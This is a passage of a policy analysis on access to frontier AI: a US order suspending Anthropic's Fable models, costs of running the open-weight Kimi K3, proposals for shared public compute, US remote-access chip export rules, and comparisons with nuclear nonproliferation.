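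Some saw the cutoff as a reason to turn to open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis saying that Europe must have its own language models and open-weight models "or face digital colonization". It also cites the security executive Alex Stamos, who said that American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. France mentioned the cutoff when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier.

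The suspension revived a debate in India about dependence on foreign technology, according to *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026). The South African commentator johanosteyn objected that the settlement between the government and the company "had nothing to do with the interests of users in Johannesburg, Nairobi, Lagos".

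Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, gives the most developed African analysis. She writes that African governments read about the order in the news three days later. Unlike Europe, they have almost no AI infrastructure to fall back on or bargain with. She compares the episode to American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, when companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad. The European Union secured looser rules for its members first, and African states later benefited from terms they had not shaped.

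Abdillahi doubts that the obvious precautions would help soon. Requiring American companies to run their models in African data centres would not stop a similar order, because US export law applies to the company and its technology wherever the servers are. Switching to Chinese suppliers would replace one foreign dependency with another. African models could take five to ten years to build. She wants African governments to negotiate jointly for a say in decisions about restoring access, which she considers the only option that works as quickly as the problem arises.

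### What a fast shutdown is worth

Anthropic stopped Fable, a model in use around the world, within hours of receiving the letter, which nobody could do to Kimi K3. If Fable had been helping criminals shut down hospitals, stopping it that quickly would have saved lives, which is a strong safety argument for hosted access. But foreign users had no time to prepare and no say in the decision, and nothing in the mechanism distinguishes a well-founded emergency order from a mistaken or political one.

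The episode showed that access can be shut off, but not that doing so prevented any harm. The shutdown also hurt defenders, who lost the models along with everyone else. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best tools from defenders without a real risk to justify it. After a shutdown, attackers also still know about any flaws they have already found with a model's help.

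Withdrawing access carelessly also weakens the safety argument for hosted models, because customers who have lost access once have good reason to move to open-weight models, whose use nobody can monitor or shut off.

### Notice, fair criteria and appeal

A notice period would give users time to move their work elsewhere, but in a real emergency it would also give attackers time to act. One solution would be to let a government suspend a model immediately for perhaps two weeks, after which the order would lapse unless officials had published their reasons and consulted other agencies. Providers could also move most users to a weaker model during a suspension instead of cutting them off. Fable already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could in principle send all requests there.

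Nationality is a bad criterion for most purposes because it is weak evidence of what a person intends to do. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* observes that a global law firm might have to sort its staff by citizenship instead of by role. Better criteria would be the user's purpose, security and record. By November Anthropic had moved some way towards this. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), security and life-science organisations can apply for that model through verification programmes, and it costs the same as the public version. A small hospital would still need someone to fill in the application and meet the security requirements.

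Governments will not stop using nationality as a criterion altogether, because foreign intelligence services do use front companies. But they could still be required to cite evidence about a particular country or customer. The military-intelligence regulation behind the June order applies only to certain countries, and an order with the same limits would not have affected Kenya or Canada.

An appeal needs a standard for judging the decision. Anthropic and several partners have drafted one for bypasses. It scores how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure. Companies should not write the final version alone, because a lenient scale would protect their sales. But with even a rough public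 scale, both sides in June would have had to argue about the same facts.

It is less clear who could bring an appeal. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The company had a direct complaint because it had employees in Canada. A Ugandan ministry would find it much harder to bring such a suit, and might lose weeks of service before a judge heard it. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, suggests that the US government review leading models with trusted partners in the G7 and the international network of safety institutes. That would give allies a hearing but exclude most developing countries, unless bodies such as the African Union also took part.

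These remedies would make an unjustified cutoff shorter and less likely, but not impossible, because a government can amend its own procedures, as India found when American law changed the terms of its reactor fuel. An institution that cannot tolerate any interruption therefore needs a downloaded model as a backup, even if it uses a stronger hosted one every day. For the clinic, a small translation model on its own computer would be enough. A national cybersecurity agency would have to fall back on the strongest open-weight model available at the time, and would need enough computing power to run it.

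## Compute-sharing: what it offers and what it costs

A ministry can download Kimi K3 for free, but it needs chips, reliable electricity and skilled staff to run it. Compute-sharing gives countries or researchers the use of computing capacity they do not own. Supporters of open models see it as a way to make the weights useful. It also interests people who fear open release, because whoever runs the chips can see some of what users do with them.

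### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI publishes them in a format called MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits, so together they take up 1.4 terabytes. K3 can answer at normal speed only if all the weights fit in the chips' own memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so K3 would need at least ten.

The actual download is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because in MXFP4 every 32 weights share an extra 8-bit scaling factor, and developers usually keep some parts of a model in a more precise format. Holding it takes twelve H200 chips, not counting working memory for the text the model is reading and writing. H200s generally come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is sixteen. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can hold the model, and Dell lists one as compatible. The clusters of 64 or more that Moonshot AI recommends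 are for serving many users at once.

K3 consists largely of 896 blocks called experts and uses 16 of them for each token, so it uses only 104 billion weights at a time. This greatly reduces calculation but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Rental prices vary with the supplier and the contract. At an assumed 3 dollars per chip-hour, sixteen chips cost about 420,000 dollars a year and 64 cost about 1.7 million. Hosted access is far cheaper for a small user. Moonshot's launch price in July was 3 dollars per million tokens of input and 15 dollars per million of output, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. If a consultation at a clinic takes 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including the reasoning that K3 always does before it answers, it costs 3.6 cents. Fifty consultations a day then cost about 660 dollars a year. Renting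 sixteen chips would be cheaper only above 32,000 consultations a day, if the chips could keep up, and while a national health service might reach that number, a clinic would not.

A small model avoids the problem. One with 8 billion weights takes 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each and runs on a good laptop.

The cost of hardware holds back criminals as well as ministries, but it obstructs steady public services more than some of the worst misuse. A ministry needs its chips all year, while a criminal who needs K3 for one day could rent sixteen chips for about 1,150 dollars. Someone with a single question could even do without them by keeping the weights on an ordinary computer's disk. The computer would have to read about 52 gigabytes for each token, which takes around seven seconds on a fast drive, so a 2,000-token answer would take about four hours. That is much too slow for a hospital or for a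 hacking campaign with thousands of steps, but it is fast enough for someone who wants one set of instructions for making a weapon.

### Where the compute is

American and Chinese companies control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to a joint statement by two civil-society networks, published in July by the African digital-rights organisation CIPESA (2026). The statement gives no source for the figure. It is close to the combined share of AI supercomputing performance in the estimate Gomes cites, but the two figures measure different things. An American company's data centre in Malaysia is Malaysian by location but American by control, and control matters more to a country worried about being cut off.

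Even large developing countries have very little computing power. A panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* put Brazil's share at 1 per cent of the world's data centres and 0.2 per cent of its computing power. Brazil has about 2.6 per cent of the world's people, so its share of computing power is roughly a thirteenth of its share of population. The difference between the two figures shows why counting data centres is misleading, since many store files or run websites and could not run a large model.

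### The proposed Global Fund on AI

The simplest form of compute-sharing is funding. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The Secretary-General's detailed proposal, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), followed in July 2025. It sorts countries into five levels, from those with unstable electricity, few specialists and no AI strategy to those that develop large models.

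The fund would help countries at the lowest level reach what the document calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity. This consists of some skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and a part in international work on AI. A country with this capacity could try out AI in its public services and write informed rules. The document does not specify a number of chips. For the poorest countries it suggests a small amount of local compute, supplemented by cloud services, because private investors expect too little return there. These countries would also reuse models that others have trained, and the document recommends open-source and shared models for that purpose. The proposal therefore depends on somebody continuing to provide models.

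The document proposes a starting fund of 1 to 3 billion dollars over two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of it voluntarily, and technology platforms might contribute 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, this levy would have to cover 6 trillion dollars' worth of transactions to raise 3 billion. The document's precedent, an airline ticket charge for global health, has raised about 2.5 billion dollars since 2006, so a voluntary levy is unlikely to fill the fund quickly.

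António Guterres adopted the upper figure as his target at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) quotes him calling it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". In July he told the Shanghai conference that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was therefore still a proposal two years after the advisory body recommended it, and neither news report mentions any pledges. An African summit in 2025 resolved to create a 60-billion-dollar AI fund, but the United Nations document warns that several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from. The document also counts 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that recent international funding might not cover at all.

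The following estimates show what $3 billion could buy if the fund spent it all on one thing. The chip prices are assumptions.

| Purchase | Price | What 3 billion dollars buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed in data centres | 50,000 dollars each | 60,000 chips, without electricity or staff |
| Rented chips, running for four years | 3 dollars per chip-hour | About 28,500 chips |
| Hosted use of Kimi K3 | 3.6 cents per consultation | About 83 billion consultations |

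The United Nations counts 92 states as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries. If the fund spent half its money on rented chips and left the other half for training, data and everything else, an equal split would give each state about 155 chips for four years, enough for two clusters of the size Moonshot recommends for K3. This would be a real improvement for a country that has none, but 155 chips are too few to develop a rival to K3.

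Hosted access buys by far the most answers for the money, but it gives the recipient no chips and no control. A fund that measured success by the number of people served would tend to choose it, but helping countries become independent would mean serving fewer people at first.

Electricity is an extra cost. Each chip draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 64-chip cluster needs about 100 kilowatts day and night. In a country with frequent power cuts, it also needs batteries or a generator.

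### Pooled public facilities

The signatories of the civil-society statement, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, are networks of digital-rights groups from developing countries (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). Besides money, they want "a global facility for public compute" and suggest a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where many countries share machines that few could afford alone. A central hub would coordinate a network of research centres that innovators and researchers from developing countries could use. The groups point out that open-source models often depend on private companies' infrastructure even for hosting and distribution.

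CERN is a good model for sharing compute among researchers but a poor one for running public services. A physicist can wait months for time on an accelerator, and a linguist fine-tuning a model for Hausa can wait for a free week, but a clinic needs its translation while the patient is in the room. A facility that served both would have to reserve some chips for services and leave them partly idle at quiet times, which raises the cost of each answer. The members would also have to keep paying for new chips, because chips become outdated within a few years.

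Smaller groups of countries have gone further than the global proposal. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool chips, infrastructure and expertise. Its examples include the AI plans of the European Union and Brazil. Brazil's plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African initiative offers computing priced in local currencies, which helps because a university whose budget is in naira or shillings can lose half its computing time when the currency falls against the dollar.

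### India's subsidised chips

The IndiaAI Mission is the largest programme of this kind in a developing country. It aims to provide more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Private data-centre companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users such as start-ups and universities. In late 2025 it advertised a subsidised price of about 65 rupees, or 70 US cents, per chip-hour. That price covers a mix of chips, including older ones, so it is not directly comparable with the 3 dollars assumed above for an H200. If it did apply to H200s, running K3 on sixteen of them all year would cost about 100,000 dollars.

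The subsidy means India doesn't have to build every data centre itself, and a user who dislikes one supplier can go to another. But it works because India has a large market that attracts suppliers. Malawi could offer the same subsidy and find that no company had chips there to rent out. India's total is also small for its population, at roughly one chip for every 38,000 people.

At the New Delhi summit, the Indian official Saurabh Garg outlined Maitri, a proposed platform for sharing AI resources among countries. Smaller countries could gain from using India's chips at Indian prices, but Indian users would presumably get priority when both needed the same chips.

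### What an operator can check

How much the operator of shared compute can see depends on what it provides. If it hosts the model, it sees every request. If it only rents out chips and users load their own software, it knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can monitor electricity use and network traffic. A large training run keeps many chips busy together for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while answering questions uses chips in shorter, less regular bursts.

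None of this reliably reveals what the chips are being used for. Sixteen chips running K3 might be used to summarise court files or to look for weaknesses in a bank's software. Suspicious traffic may reveal an attack on outside networks, but not a conversation about a pathogen. The customer may also be a front company, or may resell the time to someone the operator doesn't know. An operator could learn more by reading users' data, but the clinic would lose the privacy that made an open model attractive.

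Some proposals would build part of the checking into the chips. In remote attestation, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of which program it has loaded. An outsider can verify the signature without seeing the data. A regional centre could prove that it ran only a version of K3 with filters while keeping patients' words private. This would not prove that the filters caught every dangerous request.

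Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This would show that a chip sold to Kenya had not gone to Shanghai, but not whether somebody in Shanghai was using it over the internet.

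Gomes's proposal for periodic reauthorisation would go further, since a chip would lose some capability if nobody renewed its permission. All these methods share two weaknesses. The owner has the chip in its own building for years and may find a way to tamper with it. Recipients also have to trust whoever holds the keys, most likely an American manufacturer under American law, so a country that accepted such chips to escape a foreign cloud provider might give another foreign company the power to restrict them.

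### The American rule on remote access

In January 2026 the United States began requiring, as one condition of exporting certain advanced chips to China, that the recipient screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. A much broader rule followed in November.

Before that rule, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could legally rent them in another country. The Commerce Department's earlier opinions on cloud services had left rented computing power outside its export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly works around that position by attaching the condition to the chips. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect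 three days later. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them, or nearly twelve of Moonshot's recommended clusters. A Chinese company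 could therefore still run K3 abroad for many users, but training a successor within the limit would be slow. The condition also applies if a data centre changes its customers later, even if its owner took no part in the original sale.

The rule is aimed at China but also affects plans for sharing compute among developing countries. The American arms-embargo list includes some very poor countries, such as Somalia and South Sudan. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share work as a single system, which is close to what the civil-society groups propose. A public network that used American chips might therefore have to add up the compute all its sites provided to companies from embargoed countries, and either keep the total below the limit or ask suppliers to obtain licences.

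Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand face a more immediate problem. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, because American officials fear the chips will be diverted to China. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian university can. The rule favours renting from American companies over owning the chips in Brazil, which was planning to share computing power with its neighbours and with Africa.

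The new rule also formally removes most of the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, including its export category for closed models' weights. The new rule may still change, because the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve affected customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

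### Borrowed compute and regional ownership

Critics of compute-sharing object that a country can lose access to chips it borrows. A donor may end its programme, and a host may give priority to its own users or obey its government's order to cut a borrower off. The country would still have any weights it had downloaded, but it would have nothing to run the largest models on. India was in a similar position at Tarapur, where it had the reactors but depended on others for fuel.

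Regional ownership is the usual reply. If a group of African countries owned a data centre and set its rules together, no outside company could close their accounts or raise the price. Once delivered, a chip is also more like a reactor than like fuel, because it keeps working for years without new deliveries. This is a considerable advantage over hosted access, which Anthropic had to end within hours in June.

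But the data centre's owners would still depend on suppliers for replacement chips and software updates, and under the November rule American conditions still apply to the chips after the sale. A reserve of chips, modelled on the nuclear fuel bank, would help less than a reserve of uranium because stored chips become outdated. Buying Chinese chips would reduce American leverage and increase China's, particularly if the chips came with the preferential terms Beijing promises members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Buying from both countries would limit the leverage of each, but would require maintaining two sets of software and skills.

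Regional ownership also makes members depend on the country that hosts the building, supplies the electricity and enforces its own laws there. A small neighbour could find that government no more reliable than a distant one, unless the founding agreement guaranteed it a fixed share of chip-hours and a vote on any suspension. The proposed Global Fund has a similar problem, because the United Nations document does not specify how many seats representatives of the recipients, donors and UN bodies would each have on its steering committee.

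The more control the recipients have, the less a foreign supplier can check. A regional centre that owns its chips and holds its own weights may not let outsiders see anything. Its members could agree to inspections or attestation in return for better chips. But the supplier would have to decide whether those checks were good enough to justify strengthening a facility it could no longer switch off.

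## Whether sharing under safeguards restrains or spreads dangerous technology

Nuclear exporters have been deciding whether to share technology under safeguards since the 1950s, and political scientists have tried to measure the results. Some find that civilian help made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons, while others find that it gave suppliers a way to stop them.

### Studies that link help to weapons

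In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) statistically analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. The link held even for help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". A country that already has physicists and a reactor can start a weapons programme more cheaply, so a smaller threat may be enough to tempt it. India's use of plutonium from a Canadian reactor fits this account.

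Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar link in 2014 for the IAEA's own aid with the nuclear fuel cycle. Such aid is a small part of the agency's work. Most of its projects are in fields such as medicine, farming and radiation safety.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig's own study, *Importing the Bomb*, points to a narrower cause. He found that sensitive transfers, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs, were an important determinant of which countries got nuclear weapons. If those transfers cause most of the harm, an exporter can refuse them and sell reactors fairly freely, but if Fuhrmann is right, even a scholarship for a physicist carries some risk.

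### Miller's contrary finding

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked whether countries that built nuclear power stations went on to seek weapons. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, and examined what American intelligence agencies knew and when the United States imposed sanctions. In the table, an energy programme means a power reactor that is operating or under construction, except in the first row, which counts only operating reactors.

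| Comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting reactors under construction too | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
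| American assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking weapons spent under American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first two rows give opposite results because so few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons. The percentages correspond to fifteen new weapons programmes, of which one began in a country with a working power reactor and four began in countries with a reactor working or under construction. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, an energy programme on the broader definition raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, which he could not distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven. He concedes that such rare events limit what the statistics can detect, so his result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

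One of Miller's two reasons why power stations did not lead to more bombs is that they attract attention. A country that builds one buys foreign equipment, accepts IAEA safeguards and gives spies something to watch. The intelligence figures support this. American agencies were right about as often for countries with energy programmes as for those without, but when they were wrong about countries with programmes, they mostly overestimated the threat. That tendency helps to prevent weapons, but it also brings governments under suspicion for things they have not done.

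The other reason is that recipients come to depend on the supplier. When Taiwanese officials discussed American pressure over their nuclear work in 1977, most said Taiwan had to accept the demands, because nuclear power would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat. Sweden had designed its energy programme in the 1940s partly to yield plutonium for weapons, but came to rely so heavily on American technology that using the programme for weapons would have crippled it.

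All three were friendly with the United States, and Miller treats them as easy cases. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. Help also spread the ability to make bombs more widely than bombs themselves. Of 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, 15 had energy programmes.

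### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann's study counts agreements, while Miller's counts reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Under such an agreement, the supplier might train some physicists but have nothing valuable to withhold later. Miller himself suggests that political restraints are stronger on energy programmes than on the wider range of cooperation.

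Selection could also distort either result. A government that already wants a bomb may seek civilian help as a cover, in which case the ambition explains the agreement. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that suppliers favour allies, democracies and their enemies' enemies, with very little sign that concern about proliferation guided them. An enemy's enemy often has a dangerous neighbour, and might have sought weapons without any help. Countries that build nuclear power stations, however, may already have less reason to want the bomb. Miller controlled for rivalries, alliances and recent conflicts, but researchers cannot assign reactors at random, so some bias may remain.

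The period studied matters because suppliers' conditions became stricter. Reactors sold in 1956 often came with weak conditions, but after India's 1974 test most major suppliers required customers to join nonproliferation agreements. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) uses case studies of governments' decisions to show that the offer of technology persuaded states, including Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Studies that count only weapons programmes miss this benefit. However, Miller still found no significant effect when he reran his analysis on the years after 1968, so the change in conditions cannot explain the whole disagreement.

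Petrovics (2021) finds in *The Right Tool* that, from 1945 to 2012, offers of lasting cooperation worked best at getting governments to give up weapons programmes they had already begun. This supports Miller's point about dependence, since lasting cooperation also gives the recipient something to lose.

The Energy for Growth Hub, which favours nuclear power in developing countries, makes a cruder argument that is common in debates about nuclear exports: more than thirty countries have commercial nuclear plants, but only nine have nuclear weapons. This shows that nuclear power does not always lead to weapons, but not whether foreign help raised the risk. Judging that would require knowing how many of the nine would have built weapons without help.

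The findings are compatible if help that only taught skills raised the risk, while help that kept the recipient dependent on its suppliers gave those suppliers some control. No study has tested this directly, but it fits both Fuhrmann's result about training and Miller's about power stations.

That control also depends on who else is selling. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, a speech by an American official, argues that global standards improve in proportion to American suppliers' commercial success. This view suits a government promoting its own exports, but it has some merit. By 2017, American companies had won export sales for only four of the sixty reactors under construction worldwide. Egypt is buying its reactors from Russia and has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections.

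### Whether the promised help arrived

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the most visible result of the promise in Article IV. In 2024 the agency spent 156 million dollars on it across about 150 countries and territories, or roughly one million each. That pays for training, instruments and expert visits, but not for a power station. Members finance inspections through compulsory dues but most technical cooperation through voluntary contributions, an arrangement that developing countries have long disliked.

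The benefits have been uneven. The agency has helped countries to breed hardier crops, control insect pests and treat cancer. Yet when it launched a cancer programme called Rays of Hope in 2022, more than twenty African countries had no radiotherapy. South Africa still has the continent's only working nuclear power station. Export controls explain at most a small part of these gaps, since a country also needs money, trained staff and a large enough electricity grid.

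The IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium is a more specific attempt to keep the promise. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered $50 million for a fuel reserve if governments added another $100 million. The United States gave about $49 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan gave a smaller sum and agreed to host the reserve. The IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010, with Brazil and South Africa among the countries that abstained. The first uranium reached a metals plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, in October 2019.

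The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough to fuel a large reactor with one full load. A country may buy from it if an exceptional event has interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, have no unresolved compliance question before the IAEA's board, and pay the market price in advance. It does not have to give up enrichment, which addresses the suspicion that Bush's proposal aroused in 2004.

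No country is known to have drawn on the bank. The market may work well enough without it, suppliers may see less point in cutting off a customer that has an alternative, or few governments may consider the bank useful. The bank is also limited because it stores uranium, not finished fuel rods, and only twelve countries made rods for the most common type of reactor when Miller wrote. It would also have refused to supply India's Tarapur plant, for nearly the same reason the United States did.

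### The biological and chemical conventions

Two later treaties, like the nuclear bargain, combine limits on weapons with a commitment to share technology for peaceful uses. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons, and in Article X its members promise "the fullest possible exchange" of materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, make the same promise for chemistry in Article XI.

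The chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which confirmed in July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last chemical weapons any member had declared. The biological convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, joined it and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of checks, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing, among other things, that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

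Exporting countries again formed a group to coordinate their controls. The Australia Group began meeting in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and covers weapons ingredients, microbes and dual-use equipment. Developing countries object that its controls contradict Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Iran has been among the loudest critics. Members reply that both conventions also forbid them to help anyone make such weapons.

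Biology is a closer comparison with AI than nuclear power is. A laboratory can grow any quantity of a microbe from one small vial, so inspectors learn little from an inventory. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a toxin. Most of the danger lies in what people know how to do, which inspectors can't lock away.

The rules for sharing flu viruses are a more exact bargain than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under rules that WHO members adopted in 2011, companies that use its network of flu laboratories pay a yearly contribution, and vaccine makers that receive samples must promise some of their output or other help in a pandemic. No flu pandemic has tested those promises yet, but governments can at least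 check whether a company has kept them. Nobody can check that for the treaty's promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear technology.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

IAEA safeguards depend on accounting for nuclear material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras. If someone removes a few kilograms, the records no longer match the stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal it. Chips are the part of AI for which nuclear accounting is a useful guide, because they can be counted.

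Reactor fuel and bomb material also differ in their share of uranium-235, which anyone with the right instrument can measure. Most of the atoms that must be removed to make bomb material are already gone from reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant that loses none of these removes about 845 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 per cent, a normal level for reactor fuel, and only about 150 more to reach 90 per cent, which is weapons-grade. Even so, an inspector can take a sample and find out whether an operator has enriched uranium further than declared. No such measurement separates a safe model from a dangerous one, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software does the same work for the hospital's technician as for an extortionist. Filtering the training data, still unproven in the largest models, is the nearest equivalent to fuel that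 is hard to turn into a bomb.

Nuclear technology and open-weight AI differ less in their number of suppliers than in how much harm one defector can do. Eleven of the twelve countries that made fuel rods belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the strongest open-weight models also come from only a few companies. But a country that ignores the group's rules sells a plant to one customer over several years, while other countries can watch by satellite, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights supplies every customer in the world on the same day, including those it would have refused. Nuclear exporters could therefore tolerate some gaps in the group's membership, but an agreement on weights would fail if a single capable developer stayed outside.

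Nobody inspects the people who download a model. Testing before release may catch a dangerous model, but it does not show what people do with a model that passes.

Miller and Fuhrmann both studied governments, which also limits what their findings can show about AI. Sanctions can threaten the fuel supplies, trade and alliances of a government with power stations, but a ransomware gang has no reactor to keep supplied. The restraints that held Taiwan back would apply to AI mainly where the user is a state, or where a state is willing to police the users on its territory.

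### What carries over

Conditions restrain a recipient only while it still needs something from the supplier, as it does with hosted access or a steady supply of new chips but not with a downloaded model. A downloaded model is more like the training of scientists in Fuhrmann's data than the power stations in Miller's. The treaty is therefore evidence about sharing hosted models and data centres under supervision. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect that conditions on published weights would hold.

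Recipients resent this same dependence, as India did over Tarapur. A supplier cannot convincingly guarantee supply while keeping full power to cut a customer off. The fuel bank reduces this conflict by setting the conditions in advance and leaving the decision to an international body. Providers of hosted models or shared computing power could copy that arrangement, though the bank has never been tested in a crisis.

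An offer also has to be better than what the recipient can get without conditions. Egypt joined the treaty partly for Western technology and later found another seller. In AI the alternative is free, because a ministry can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without accepting inspections or joining a treaty. It might still accept conditions in return for chips, trained staff or hosted use of a clearly stronger model. How much it would accept depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the hosted one.

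## Whether tiers and shared compute could form a lasting agreement

Several researchers have tried to work out what governments with leading AI companies could offer other countries, and what conditions they could ask for in exchange. They call the offer benefit-sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains to other countries faster than the market would.

### Frameworks that join benefit to restriction

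*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford University, proposes sharing AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities. Technology transfer and nonproliferation roughly match the promises in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Redistribution has no counterpart there, and it is useful because giving a country money doesn't give anyone a dangerous model. But no pillar corresponds to the treaty's article on disarmament, so a country asked to go without the most dangerous models could fairly object that the companies that have them would keep them.

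*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several motives for sharing. Some supporters want poorer countries to grow, others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves, and others want to advance their own government's foreign policy. What they should share depends on the motive. Chips and training help a country build its own systems, while cheaper subscriptions reach more people but leave control with the supplier. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost 20 dollars a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

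The GovAI report also suggests making access conditional on joining international safety agreements. Every country gains if all follow common safety rules, but each is tempted to leave the burden to others, and the promise of AI access could outweigh that temptation. One version, which the report compares to Atoms for Peace, is an American-led alliance whose members would develop AI safely and keep high-risk models from outsiders. Dennis and colleagues say bargains of this kind have succeeded in other fields. The nuclear record is more mixed, as India's 1974 test showed.

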